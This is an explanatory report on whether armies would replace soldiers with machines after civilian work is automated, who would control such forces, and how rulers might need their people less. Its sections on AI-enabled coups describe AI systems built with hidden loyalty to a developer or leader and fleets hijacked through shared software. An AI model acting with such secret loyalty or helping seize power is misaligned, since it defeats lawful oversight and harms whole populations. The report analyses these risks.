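# Robot soldiers: whether armies would automate after civilian work, and who would control them

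## Human soldiers, armed machines and the questions at issue

A robot soldier is a machine that does a combat task a human soldier did before. It may be a drone, a boat, a gun on a post or a tracked vehicle, and it need not look human. Armies already use such machines beside their human troops. The larger question is what would happen if machines took over most of the work of armies and police, because human soldiers decide whether to obey each order.

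Suppose a government orders a company of about a hundred young conscripts to fire on a crowd in the capital. Some of the conscripts come from the same streets as the demonstrators. The order passes through a general, a colonel and a captain, and any of them can delay it, ask for it in writing or claim that the trucks won't start. Each conscript then has to pull a trigger, and some may fire over people's heads. If enough of them put down their rifles, the order fails, and the government has to worry that they will turn against it.

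If the same order goes to a fleet of armed machines, it travels through a network as a command, and every machine acts on it if the software accepts it. The order can still fail if a radio link drops, a technician cuts the power, or limits in the software block fire on unarmed people. But machines lack the reasons a soldier might have to refuse, such as a relative in the crowd or fear of a trial if the government falls.

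This contrast simplifies both sides. Many soldiers have fired on crowds when ordered to, and any fleet that exists today needs many people to launch, load and repair it. Still, the difference is real, and this report uses the term "refusal check" for the limit on rulers that comes from needing people who may refuse orders.

If machines came to do most civilian work, would armies automate too? Who would control the robot soldiers? And would populations lose power over their governments?

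The starting assumption is civilian labour automation, in which machines do most paid civilian work, both physical and mental. The physical work matters because much of any army drives, cooks, carries, repairs and stands guard, and software that could replace only office workers could not do those jobs. An automated force is an army or police force in which machines do most of the combat, support and maintenance work. A country with thousands of drones does not have an automated force if it also has thousands of people flying and repairing them.

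The answer to one of the three questions may not settle the others. An army might automate almost completely, but the population's position might change little if authority over the army stays spread across a cabinet, a legislature, the courts and several rival services. Another army might keep most of its human soldiers while the ruler acquires a single automated brigade and stations it near the palace. That brigade could matter more to the people in the square than ten automated divisions on a distant frontier.

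### Remote operation and autonomy

A remotely operated weapon is an uncrewed weapon that a person moves and fires from a distance. By the autumn of 2022 Israel had mounted two robotic guns on a guard tower above the al-Aroub refugee camp in the West Bank and placed a similar weapon in Hebron. The guns can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets at protesters, and they use artificial intelligence (AI) to track targets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank* (2022). In a statement to Haaretz, cited in VICE's *Israel Deploys AI-Powered Turret in the West Bank*, an army spokesman said the Hebron weapon was for dispersing crowds and ruled out using it to fire live ammunition remotely. A 19-year-old who lives under the tower at al-Aroub told Euronews (2022) that a soldier "presses a button or something" and the gun then fires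 by itself. He could not see the soldier's screen from below, but by his account a person still chooses whom to shoot at and when.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the V2U, a Russian loitering munition, or drone that circles over an area until it dives on a target. Russia deployed it in February 2025. It can reportedly find, choose and strike a target without an operator where jamming has cut the radio link. The label "autonomous" comes from Ukrainian intelligence, an enemy service, so the details call for some caution. The basic ability dates back at least to the early 1990s, when Israel's Harpy drone could detect and destroy enemy radar transmitters. Telling an armed rioter from a bystander is much harder than finding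 a radar transmitter, which gives off a signal that a sensor can home in on.

Many weapons fall between these two. *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense directive that governs such weapons, has a "semi-autonomous" category for them. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and rank possible targets and time the shot, so long as an operator has selected the individual target or the specific group of targets. The West Bank guns, as the young man described them, would probably fit this category. The directive also has a category for operator-supervised autonomous weapons, which select their own targets while a person watches and can call off the attack.

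These are American definitions, and other governments need not share them. The Congressional Research Service, which prepares briefings for the US Congress, notes that international forums have not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. It adds that the American definitions depend on what the human operator does and hardly at all on how advanced the technology is. This makes them useful for questions about obedience, because a ruler who fears refusal needs to know whose agreement the weapon requires. A crude machine that requires nobody's agreement is more useful to him than an advanced one with a reluctant operator.

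Remote operation matters because it can reduce the number of people a government needs. The American arms company Anduril advertises teams of cheap drones under one human operator. If one person can run twenty machines, fifty people can do the work of a thousand, not counting mechanics. Fifty people are far easier to select for loyalty, pay well and monitor, though each of them can still refuse. Autonomy can remove people from the firing decision. Someone still has to activate the weapon and set its search area, but they do so in advance and may never learn whom it attacked.

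The step from a weapon that needs a human's decision to fire to one that doesn't can be short. Anduril markets its Altius drones as weapons that can carry out a whole mission while an operator only supervises. Yet in 2023 the company's chief executive told an interviewer that the operator still made the final decision to attack or abort, according to Just Security. With a weapon of that kind, a human takes part in the firing decision because policy requires it. A government that wanted to remove the operator might have to change only the policy and some settings, with no new factory or hardware to alert anybody.

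Outsiders might struggle to tell after an attack whether a weapon had acted autonomously. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones that engaged convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that the drones had acted autonomously, but the manufacturer disputes this.

### Coups, uprisings and defection

A country's security forces are its army, police and intelligence services. A coup is an illegal seizure of state power by people inside the state, often officers. In a self-coup, someone who already holds office seizes unlawful powers, as when a president sends troops to close the legislature and then rules by decree. In a popular uprising, large numbers of the public try to make a government yield or leave through demonstrations, strikes or armed force.

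Soldiers or police defect when they refuse orders, stand aside or change sides. Standing aside is the easiest of these to overlook, but it can be enough to bring down a government. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people might lose influence little by little as AI replaces them, points out that when a government has made enemies of its own forces, they can overthrow it or let others do so. The paper also distinguishes refusal by a whole organisation from refusal by one person in it. A regiment that stays in barracks and a policeman who looks the other way are both defecting, but only the regiment is likely to affect the outcome by itself.

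Whether armed machines would make coups easier or harder depends heavily on who controls them before the coup begins. An officer who plots a coup has to recruit other officers, and anyone he approaches could betray him. If the machines obeyed him, he would need to approach fewer people. If they obeyed only the lawful government, he would face a garrison he could not persuade to join him.

A leader who plans a self-coup already has some of those controls. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, notes that even dictators rely on other people today, if only because military force requires personnel. It describes how military and government leaders could replace their personnel with AI systems loyal to them alone, and would then not need to win human supporters. The forecast concerns AI that surpasses the best human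 experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber attack. It also rests on the large assumption that the leader can make the systems loyal to himself and keep them loyal.

Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, covers two further cases that the usual terms for seizing power don't describe well. A private group that was never part of the state might build its own armed force, controlled by its own AI, and seize power. Or an elected leader might use AI to dismantle the checks on his office, perhaps without committing any single unlawful act that would justify calling it a self-coup.

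### Who might control an armed machine

When a conscript fires a rifle, it is fairly clear who fired. It is harder to tell who or what controls an armed machine, because there are at least seven candidates: the head of government, the officers, the operator, the manufacturer, the AI developer, an intruder, and the rules built into the machine. Several of them may have some control at the same time.

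In many countries the head of government has the strongest formal claim to control the armed forces, but currently exercises it through other people. A president who orders an air strike relies on others to fly the aircraft. With an automated force, the order could in principle go straight from the president's office to the machines, and the system's design would determine whether anyone else had to confirm it.

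Officers plan operations and decide where, when and against whom to send a weapon. The operator is closest to the weapon and is the last person who can refuse to fire it. The American directive requires designs that let "commanders and operators" exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not fix how much judgment is appropriate. An operator may disagree with a commander and hold fire, as the reluctant conscript did. Autonomous weapons may have no such operator, in which case the officers who activate the fleet would be the last people able to refuse.

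The manufacturer may go on supplying software updates, spare parts and repairs after it sells the machine. A company that can update a fleet may also be able to disable it or change what it does. The AI developer, which trains the model that runs inside the weapon or supports it from elsewhere, can be a different company with different views. Anthropic, an American AI developer, refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March 2026 with what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions". The dispute can be seen as a private firm restraining a government, or as an unelected firm trying to set limits on a national army.

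A developer could also control military robots in secret. Forethought warns that the head of an AI project might build them with a hidden loyalty to himself. It lists leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup.

The intruder has no right to command. It might be a foreign intelligence service, a criminal group or a disgruntled technician with a password. The directive repeatedly warns of interference by "unauthorized parties" and requires weapons to be protected against tampering and cyber attack. Human armies also face treason and infiltration, but someone who wants to turn a regiment has to persuade or bribe many of its members, while one flaw in shared software might give an intruder control of every machine that runs it.

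That leaves the rules built into the machine. Some are simple. The American directive, for example, requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator for further input. More capable AI might follow broader rules, such as a bar on firing at unarmed civilians or on helping to close a parliament. Such a rule could partly replace the conscript's conscience. But people write these rules and can usually change them, so control still depends on the others on the list. AI developers also instil much of a model's behaviour through training rather than writing it out line by line, so a machine may act in ways that none of them chose.

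These candidates hold different kinds of power. An operator who can stop a strike may be unable to order one, and a developer whose model declines certain tasks has a veto over those tasks but no power to give orders. Many vetoes reassure a population that fears its own government, but a general facing an invasion will see them as ways for his army to fail.

### Why the evidence is indirect

Nobody has observed an automated force, because none exists. In September, Peniston (2026) reported in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* that the United States plans to create such a command. Officials were still setting it up in December, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The history of government offers no direct test either, because every ruler so far has needed people to do the guarding and the shooting.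 Kulveit and colleagues suggest that the significance of this dependence is hard to recognise "because we have never seen its absence".

Researchers therefore work from related cases. Theorists reason from the incentives of rulers and armies. Statisticians compare countries whose weapons and recruitment methods required more or fewer soldiers, though all those soldiers were human. Historians have records of what troops did when their commanders sent them against crowds, and reporters and analysts can watch the robots now in use, nearly always with people close by. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries and found that fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular of six military uses of AI in every country, but none of those people has lived under an automated force. Experimenters can give an AI model an unlawful order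 and see whether it complies, at least in a simulation. Laws, directives and contracts show who is supposed to be in command, and proposals for safeguards show what their proponents fear and how they hope to prevent it.

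## The argument that armies would replace soldiers once civilian work is automated

In 2024 Carl Shulman, who researches the consequences of advanced AI, gave a two-part interview to the 80,000 Hours podcast. He argued that armies would find it very hard to avoid automation in a world with thousands or even millions of robots per person. Keeping AI out of security forces in that world would be, in his words, "pretty close to just disarmament and banning war". Shulman hopes governments do disarm, but he thinks a ban would need a way to stop anyone who broke it, as a ban on nuclear weapons would. By the same reasoning, a country that gave up armed machines while its neighbours kept theirs would be nearly defenceless.

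The figure of thousands of robots per person comes from an energy budget that Shulman works through in *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the first part of his 80,000 Hours interview. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) About 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Capturing 5 or 10 per cent of that would give every living person roughly a million watts. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so if engineers could build robots as energy-efficient as bodies, each person's share would power 10,000 of them. This is an upper limit, with no estimate of when it might be reached, and reaching it would take solar panels over a large part of the planet.

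The military argument requires far fewer robots. Suppose two countries have 10 million people each. One fields a human army of 100,000. The other has one working robot per person, and one robot in twenty is fit to fight. The second country can send 500,000 robots, five for every enemy soldier, and keep its population at home. Whether five robots beat one soldier depends on how good the robots are, but the human army can't grow fast enough to make up the difference.

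Shulman thought the argument would apply once tanks and aircraft were automated and robots maintained themselves. He thought the AI of 2024 helped soldiers too little for the argument to apply to it.

### Price, losses, rivals and empty posts

Much of the argument depends on price. Companies that expect to sell millions of robots to warehouses, farms and building sites will pay for the factories and software, and an army can then buy from the same production lines. The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, argues that technologies with commercial uses generally spread much faster than purely military ones such as stealth. Railways let nineteenth-century armies move and mass troops as never before, but commercial demand for fast shipping helped speed the building of dense networks, and no country could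 easily keep a lead. Arkin and Sukhatme (2015), in *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems*, noted a similar overlap between military supply convoys and driverless cars, and between military and commercial cargo drones.

Armies could also replace robots faster than soldiers. A soldier takes about eighteen years to raise and then months or years to train, and Shulman estimates that ordinary reproduction allows a population to grow by at most around 4 per cent a year. A factory can replace a lost robot as quickly as it can build another, and it can copy the software in moments. If one robot learns to recognise a new kind of mine, a software update can give all the others the same ability.

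Another reason to replace soldiers is that fewer of them would die. Horowitz expects democracies to value AI because it puts fewer of their soldiers at risk. Arkin and Sukhatme add that when one soldier can do the work of many, a government may be able to avoid conscription, which they call "a politically indelicate issue". *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a fictional history in which governments promote drone-on-drone warfare because it saves lives and money, and machines gradually replace people as the basic units of armies. Surveys and experiments can test how much less voters care about losing machines than soldiers, but the argument requires only that politicians believe voters care less.

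Rivalry could push a government to automate its army even if it would rather keep its soldiers. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), when one country develops new military AI, others feel they must quickly match it. The paper reports that China and Russia have set targets for major military automation in 2028–2030, though a target is only evidence of intent. Industrialisation is a harsher example of what can happen to countries that fall behind. Europe's share of world manufacturing rose from about a quarter in 1790 to 62 per cent in 1900, while China's fell from about a third to 6 per cent. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 per cent of the world's land, according to CNAS (2021), an American defence think tank.

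Shulman uses nuclear technology to explain why he expects rivalry between countries to overcome their reluctance to automate. Many countries have restricted civilian nuclear power, which they could do without risking defeat in a cold war. But the major powers either built nuclear weapons or relied on an ally's. He thinks an automated economy would provide some of the same military advantage as nuclear weapons, plus economic gains far larger than nuclear power ever offered.

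But his own example suggests that states don't have to copy a rival's weapons. Most countries never built nuclear weapons, and many relied on an ally instead. Similarly, few navies copied aircraft carriers, and most countries preferred to counter them with submarines and anti-ship missiles, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of Horowitz's 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*. A small state that faces an automated force might likewise buy jammers and missiles or join an alliance, and keep its human infantry. Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that governments confident they could strike back after a nuclear attack are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces. He makes no such claim about infantry, but these governments might also feel less hurry to automate their soldiers. Rivalry therefore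 puts the most pressure to automate on states that expect to fight a conventional war and have neither nuclear weapons nor an ally to protect them.

Some countries are running out of soldiers. South Korea had 332,000 men aged 20 available for service in 2019 and expects 120,000 in 2043, according to Song (2026), in *병역자원 33만→12만…드론·로봇·AI로 바뀌는 전장*, written for a Korean news site. Higher pay cannot fix this shortage, because too few children were born. The defence ministry plans to expand its drone forces about thirtyfold by 2040. The minister also wants to cut the number of troops guarding the border fence from about 22,000 to about 6,000, using AI to detect intruders and mobile units to respond. President Lee Jae Myung has proposed cutting ordinary conscripts' service from 18 months to 10 and expanding the corps of technically trained sergeants, according to Yi (2026), in *What Lee Jae Myung's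 selective enlistment plan means for Korea's shrinking military*.

South Korea is one of the clearest cases of an army turning to machines because it is short of people, and it is doing this long before machines have taken over most civilian work. Wealthy countries with small populations or high wages face a milder version of the same pressure. Horowitz names Australia, Canada and many European states, which struggle to recruit and so have reason to buy equipment in place of soldiers.

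### Civilian robots as a military reserve

Armies have long kept reservists, people with civilian jobs who report for duty in a war. A country with a large civilian robot fleet would have a similar reserve without training or paying anyone in peacetime. Suppose a delivery company runs 50,000 driverless trucks. In an emergency, the government could requisition 10,000 of them and have them carrying ammunition two days later, without calling up any drivers. Construction robots could dig trenches and repair bridges, and warehouse robots could load shells with hardly any change to what they already do.

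Civilian robots would need more conversion to fight. A delivery robot has no armour, its radio is easy to jam, and its software has probably never had to identify someone hiding. But some of the conversion would require only new software. Horowitz points out that the MQ-9 Reaper, a remotely piloted American armed drone, would look the same from outside if an algorithm flew it. A government could write and test military software in peacetime, store it, and load it onto civilian machines when war came. It could also stockpile weapon mounts and secure radios, which cost much less than a standing army of robots.

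The factories that make civilian robots would also be a military reserve, perhaps a larger one than the robots themselves. The Stanley Center's *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes how countries used the productivity of the Industrial Revolution for total war, with steel and the internal combustion engine making tanks, submarines and aircraft possible. A robot industry could go further, since the robots it makes could also work on the assembly lines.

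Like human reservists, mobilised robots leave work undone at home. A country that sent a third of its farm machines to the front might run short of food, particularly if few people still knew how to farm. The reserve is therefore most useful in a short war, or to a country with spare robots.

A rival would find such a reserve hard to measure. Satellite images can show how many tanks are in a depot, but not whether military software is ready to install on a million delivery robots. Even if two governments both wanted to keep their armies unautomated, each might worry about how quickly the other could change its mind, and prepare for that.

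### When a robot is cheaper than a soldier

A short calculation shows when an army would save money by switching. Suppose a soldier costs *w* a year, counting pay, food, housing, training and pension. A robot costs *p* to buy, lasts *L* years and needs upkeep of *u* a year, which includes the wages of anyone who operates or repairs it. It does a fraction *e* of a soldier's work. Spreading the price over the robot's life gives a yearly cost of *p/L + u*, and replacing one soldier takes 1/*e* robots. Leaving interest aside, the army saves money by switching when

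(*p/L + u*)/*e* < *w*

All the figures below are invented, and every robot lasts four years.

| Case | Soldier (*w*) | Robot price (*p*) | Upkeep (*u*) | Share of a soldier's work (*e*) | Robot cost per soldier replaced | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly robots | $60,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 | 0.5 | $140,000 | Soldier |
| Cheap robots, wages unchanged | $60,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 | 0.5 | $40,000 | Robot |
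| Cheap robots, wages lower | $35,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 | 0.5 | $40,000 | Soldier |
| Cheap and better robots, wages lower | $35,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 | 0.8 | $25,000 | Robot |
| Cheap robots, recruits scarce | $100,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 | 0.5 | $40,000 | Robot |

In the first case, a robot costs $50,000 a year to own and $20,000 to run, and the army needs two robots to replace each soldier, for a total of $140,000. In the second case, civilian automation lowers *p* through mass production and *u* through cheaper repairs, so robots become cheaper than soldiers. But the same automation may also put people out of work, and people without other work are cheaper to recruit. In the third case, the army goes back to soldiers because they now cost less than robots, even though robots are as cheap as in the second case.

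*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models an economy in which firms and public services hire from one workforce at one common wage. If a volunteer army hires on similar terms, a fall in civilian wages would soon lower what it has to pay recruits. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) allows that machines may reduce workers' income during the transition. This could slow automation, because part of the money for building more machines may have to come from workers' savings at that stage. Falling wages might therefore make soldiers cheaper but also slow the fall in robot prices.

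Robots start out more expensive than soldiers, so their cost has to fall far enough to close the gap. In the invented figures, it has to fall by more than 57 per cent if a soldier still costs $60,000, and by more than 75 per cent if that falls to $35,000. Soldiers are likely to be the cheaper choice during partial automation, when many people have lost their jobs, the state gives them little support and robots are still clumsy. That advantage probably wouldn't last. Pay is only part of *w*, and an army still has to feed, house and equip a recruit who would serve for almost nothing. Robots also have a minimum cost, in metal and energy, but robot labour could reduce it a lot.

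Soldiers' wages might also rise. If the public shares in the wealth that machines produce, through a state income or stock ownership, armies would have to pay more to recruit people who already live comfortably. Shulman similarly argues that in a rich automated economy, few people would spend their days minding someone else's children to pay for a human nanny of their own. Presumably even fewer would want to be soldiers. The last case in the table covers these higher wages, and robots have a clear advantage there.

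Conscription complicates the comparison because a government can pay conscripts far less than they would earn elsewhere. The defence budget covers only part of a conscript's cost, and the rest falls on him and on the economy that loses his work. A conscript army may therefore put off automation longer than a volunteer one, until it runs short of conscripts, as South Korea's has.

The value of *e* also varies from task to task. A guard post staffed day and night takes four or five people on ordinary shifts. A robot sentry that needed little time for charging and repair might replace four of them, so *e* would be 4. Even the costly robot in the table would then cost $17,500 per soldier replaced. The same robot might be nearly useless at searching a flat full of frightened people, so an army that followed the formula would replace its sentries long before the soldiers who search houses.

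### Jamming, mechanics, officers and law

A robot soldier has to cope with mud, smoke and opponents who jam its radio and set out decoys, while a warehouse robot works on a flat floor with a good signal and nobody trying to destroy it. In 2015 Arkin and Sukhatme listed varied terrain, weather, seasonal change and poor communications underground among the unsolved problems of ground robots. In the formula, enemy action lowers both *L* and *e*. If the cheap robot in the table lasts six months instead of the four years it was built for, the cost of replacing a soldier rises from $40,000 to $180,000. If jamming also halves the work it can do, the cost doubles to $360,000.

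Soldiers fare badly in that kind of war too, and an army that is losing them quickly has to pay more to find others. Jamming most affects remotely operated weapons, so an army may respond by giving the machines more autonomy instead of sending people back to the front. According to *Automating the Kill Chain*, an essay on military robotics, most combat robots in Ukraine remain under full human control, with one pilot for each of the small attack drones that cause so many casualties. As autonomy improves, according to the essay, one person will manage three drones, then ten, then a hundred. Large numbers of machines can also make up for lower quality. Modern armed forces have long preferred a few expensive weapons, but Horowitz suggests that AI could reverse this preference because large swarms of cheap machines could threaten those weapons.

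The objection that robots could be deceived is harder to answer. Human soldiers differ in the mistakes they make, so in a company of a hundred someone will probably notice that a tank is made of plywood, while a hundred robots with the same software may all be fooled. An enemy can look for such a trick in secret and use it when it matters most. Robots would also have few real wars to learn from. Horowitz notes that developers would have to train AI for detecting nuclear attacks on simulated data, because there is no large record of real ones. A major war against a new opponent presents a similar difficulty, whereas a warehouse robot can repeat the same job millions of times. Armies might reasonably keep some human units as insurance even after machines were cheaper and usually better.

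Machines that fight still need people to operate and support them. Song lists operators, mechanics, data analysts and specialists who keep communications working through jamming and cyber attack. Under the South Korean plan, drone forces would grow thirtyfold, but the ministry expects its total workforce, including civilians and some reservists, to fall only from about 560,000 to about 500,000 by 2040. Career officers and sergeants would make up 63 per cent of active troops, up from 40 per cent.

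If civilian work were automated, however, machines would already do most repair and delivery work outside the army. Robots that could service a combine harvester could probably service a military truck too. South Korea's army has commissioned a study of maintenance robots and software that predicts breakdowns, and is looking at automated warehouses and supply by drone, according to Anadolu Agency's *Güney Kore ordusu, personel sayısının azalmasıyla yapay zeka ve robotik teknolojilerine yöneliyor* (2026). So although the need for mechanics is a good reason to doubt that an automated force will appear soon, it gives little reason to doubt that one could exist in the world Shulman describes.

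Automating most combat tasks is therefore far from automating all military work. An army whose machines fired nearly every shot might still depend on half a million people who could stop work. Shulman's argument that armies would automate the remaining jobs too depends on robots being able to maintain themselves and on the civilian economy having already produced such robots.

Officers may be a harder obstacle to replacing soldiers than muddy ground. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) proposed adoption-capacity theory, which holds that the spread of a new way of fighting depends on how much money it takes and how much an organisation has to change to use it. An air force can buy a better missile without changing much, but to replace its pilots it has to change whom it recruits and promotes, and perhaps its idea of what an air force is for.

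The British invented the aircraft carrier, but their navy was devoted to battleships and at first used carriers mostly to launch planes that spotted targets for the battleships' guns. The United States and Japan had less invested in battleships and saw that carriers could strike on their own. Horowitz finds a similar reluctance in the US Air Force, which is dominated by fighter pilots and has been hesitant to invest in uncrewed aircraft. He blames bureaucratic resistance for the failure to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on carriers by itself. Project Maven, which uses AI to analyse drone footage, met less resistance because it threatened no high-status job.

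Civilian automation would make robots cheaper for armies to adopt, but it would do much less to persuade commanders to abolish their own units. The theory therefore predicts uneven adoption rather than universal refusal, with younger, less settled forces going first and older, prouder ones lagging. Even long-standing objections can give way after a lost war. In the mid-nineteenth century, every European country had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph, but Prussia was the first to combine them effectively, and the others then reorganised to catch up.

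Predicting which armies will lag is harder than explaining afterwards why they did. In an exchange on H-Diplo/ISSF, a scholarly forum, critics disputed Horowitz's use of age to measure the flexibility of terrorist groups and proposed size instead. The choice of measure matters for armies too, since a large young army and a small old one would rank differently by age than by size. Horowitz concedes that outsiders may struggle to tell whether an organisation can adopt a technology until it has tried.

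Law and custom might still reserve killing for humans, though about 40 militaries have already deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, Horowitz says in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. Shulman doubts that a rule requiring human decisions would limit the role of machines for long, because a person can end up rubber-stamping whatever an AI adviser recommends. He was talking about company managers, but an operator with a minute to approve forty targets would be in much the same position.

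Governments have made firmer commitments on nuclear weapons. France, China, Britain and the United States have all said that they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions, as Horowitz notes. Those commitments cover a few decisions in a few countries, whereas a promise to keep human infantry would cover thousands of units and be very hard for rivals to check. Under a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors used neutron measurements to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nothing comparable exists for AI systems. Shulman accepts that an agreement among the great powers could slow automation significantly. Laws in one country would probably do more to keep humans approving orders to fire than to keep human soldiers in the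 army.

### Order and delay

Shulman expects that while computing power is scarce, AI will first do the work that earns the most, such as management, engineering and law. Work that pays a person $10 an hour would be automated later, and for a time AI managers might direct human labourers. If armies followed the same order, they would automate planners and intelligence analysts before riflemen and cooks, and for some years human soldiers might carry out plans written mostly by AI.

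Armies have begun to automate dangerous work before civilian work is automated. Bomb disposal robots were already saving many lives by 2015, according to Arkin and Sukhatme, although technicians usually steered them. Jhoo (2026) reports in *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems* that the South Korean defence ministry opened a centre in October 2026 to train humanoid and many-legged robots to clear mines, dispose of bombs and detect hazardous chemicals. Two days later the army demonstrated how it hopes to fight in 2040. Drones, four-legged robots and an uncrewed vehicle advanced through smoke ahead of the human troops, according to The Straits Times' *Robots first, soldiers follow* (2026).

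Slow institutions could delay the replacement of soldiers. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers what would happen if AI packed a century of technical progress into ten years. People and institutions would not speed up to match, and the paper compares their position to being awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A ten-year weapons programme would then span a century's worth of progress, and its robots would be obsolete by the time they arrived. Armies may also misjudge the machines. Horowitz describes "hype periods", when people trust a technology more than it deserves, and later "trust gaps", when it works better than they believe. An army that bought robots too early and lost a battle might then wait too long to try them again.

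Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, told 80,000 Hours that it might take several decades before the pace of war starts to exceed what humans can manage. Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman, suggested that the change could be sudden once it started, because human managers are slow to work out how to use AI, but an AI that could manage could plan its own introduction. Shulman agreed that this was very important. Generals can refuse such a plan more easily than company directors can, because a company that waits may go bankrupt, while an army in peacetime can be out of date for years before anyone finds out.

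Police forces face no foreign rival, so military competition gives them no direct reason to automate. They would still benefit from cheaper machines and from whatever their own army had already developed. Beyond that, the decision would depend on what the government wanted from them. Horowitz observes that autocracies have reason to rely on fewer humans because they don't trust their people.

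## The argument that rulers without human soldiers need their people less

A ruler who wants to use force against his own people needs other people to do it. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt (1969), in *Reflections on Violence*, argued that no government had ever rested on violence alone, since even a totalitarian ruler depends on secret police and informers. She thought only robot soldiers might change this, by removing the human factor and letting "one man with a pushbutton" destroy anyone he pleased. She also cited a forecast that robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years". The forecast was badly wrong, but her argument doesn't depend on when robot soldiers arrive.

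Soldiers' ability to refuse orders is a check on a ruler long before any of them refuse. He has to recruit them, usually from the population he may want to suppress, pay them, and keep them content enough that they don't turn on him. He also has to guess which orders they will carry out. If he expects them to refuse to shoot demonstrators, he may never give the order, leaving no refusal for historians to record. This makes the check hard to measure, because it could be strong even in a country where soldiers have never disobeyed.

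During the French protests of 1968, President Charles de Gaulle left Paris to see General Jacques Massu and other commanders. Arendt points out that he went to seek their support and had to offer concessions to get it, which means an order would not have been enough.

Rulers have long tried to make their forces less likely to refuse orders. One method is to recruit police from a different ethnic group than the people they will face, so that resentment makes them more willing to use violence. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay on weapons and political power, suggests that autonomous weapons would do the same job on a larger scale and be harder to bribe. Unlike a machine that works as its owner intends, police from outside still need wages and can change sides if the ruler looks likely to lose.

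### Guns, drones and disobedient soldiers

The economist Noah Smith (2014), in *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*, traces the power of ordinary people to cheap guns. Around 1400, warriors who had trained all their lives ruled the battlefield. Guns then let a farmer with two weeks' training shoot one of them off his horse. Military success came to depend on motivating large numbers of ordinary people, so rulers had to take some notice of what those people wanted. Smith admits that mass armies also served tyrants, but he thinks even Stalin and Mao had to win "hearts and minds" to hold power.

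Smith expects this to end when robot armies become more cost-effective than human infantry. A tyranny could then outlast any shift in public opinion, because the people who had changed their minds would no longer hold the guns. He worries less about governments than about rich people with private robot armies, whom he calls "Robot Lords".

Arendt had rejected part of this argument 45 years earlier. In her view a population could never outgun its government. The gap between the state's weapons and whatever people can gather, from beer bottles to guns, has always been so wide that better technology hardly matters. Revolutions succeed when soldiers and police stop obeying and the weapons change hands, sometimes within hours, as in Hungary in 1956.

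If she is right, robot soldiers could threaten popular power well before they are cheaper than infantry. An army that worries only about foreign enemies might wait for the price to fall, but a ruler afraid of revolt might pay double for troops that won't change sides.

Arendt's disagreement with Smith also affects how reassuring it is that citizens can own drones too. Small drones are cheap, and *Tearing at the Seams* (von Knebel 2026), a literature review on automation and democracy, cites a forecast that fully autonomous weapons will be widely available to non-state groups within two decades. On Smith's account, this might restore the bargaining power that guns once gave people, since a government facing a million armed quadcopters would have good reason to negotiate. On Arendt's account, the quadcopters would only be an improvement on beer bottles. They might make repression harder, but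 they would not replace a soldier's ability to refuse orders.

The record of armed citizens offers limited support for Smith's side. Von Knebel finds little correlation between a heavily armed population and democracy, and cites Libya, where people owned about 15.5 guns per 100 inhabitants in 2007 but still needed NATO aircraft to bring down Muammar Gaddafi. Drones may be more useful to rebels than rifles were, but they would also arm militias and criminals, and citizens would have to replace the drones they lost. If factories run without workers, whoever controls the factories can replace losses faster than anyone else. Citizens' drones would therefore offer less protection as production becomes automated, unless ordinary people controlled some of the factories.

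### The group a ruler has to satisfy

Selectorate theory is a more exact account of what rulers must give their supporters. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The version here follows Zeilberger's *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024), which restates the model with one assumption changed.

The selectorate, *S*, is everyone who might have some influence over who leads the country. The winning coalition, *W*, is the smaller group whose support the leader needs. A leader keeps the coalition loyal with public goods, such as roads or civil liberties, which benefit everybody, and with private goods, which only coalition members receive. He can keep whatever he doesn't spend on these goods.

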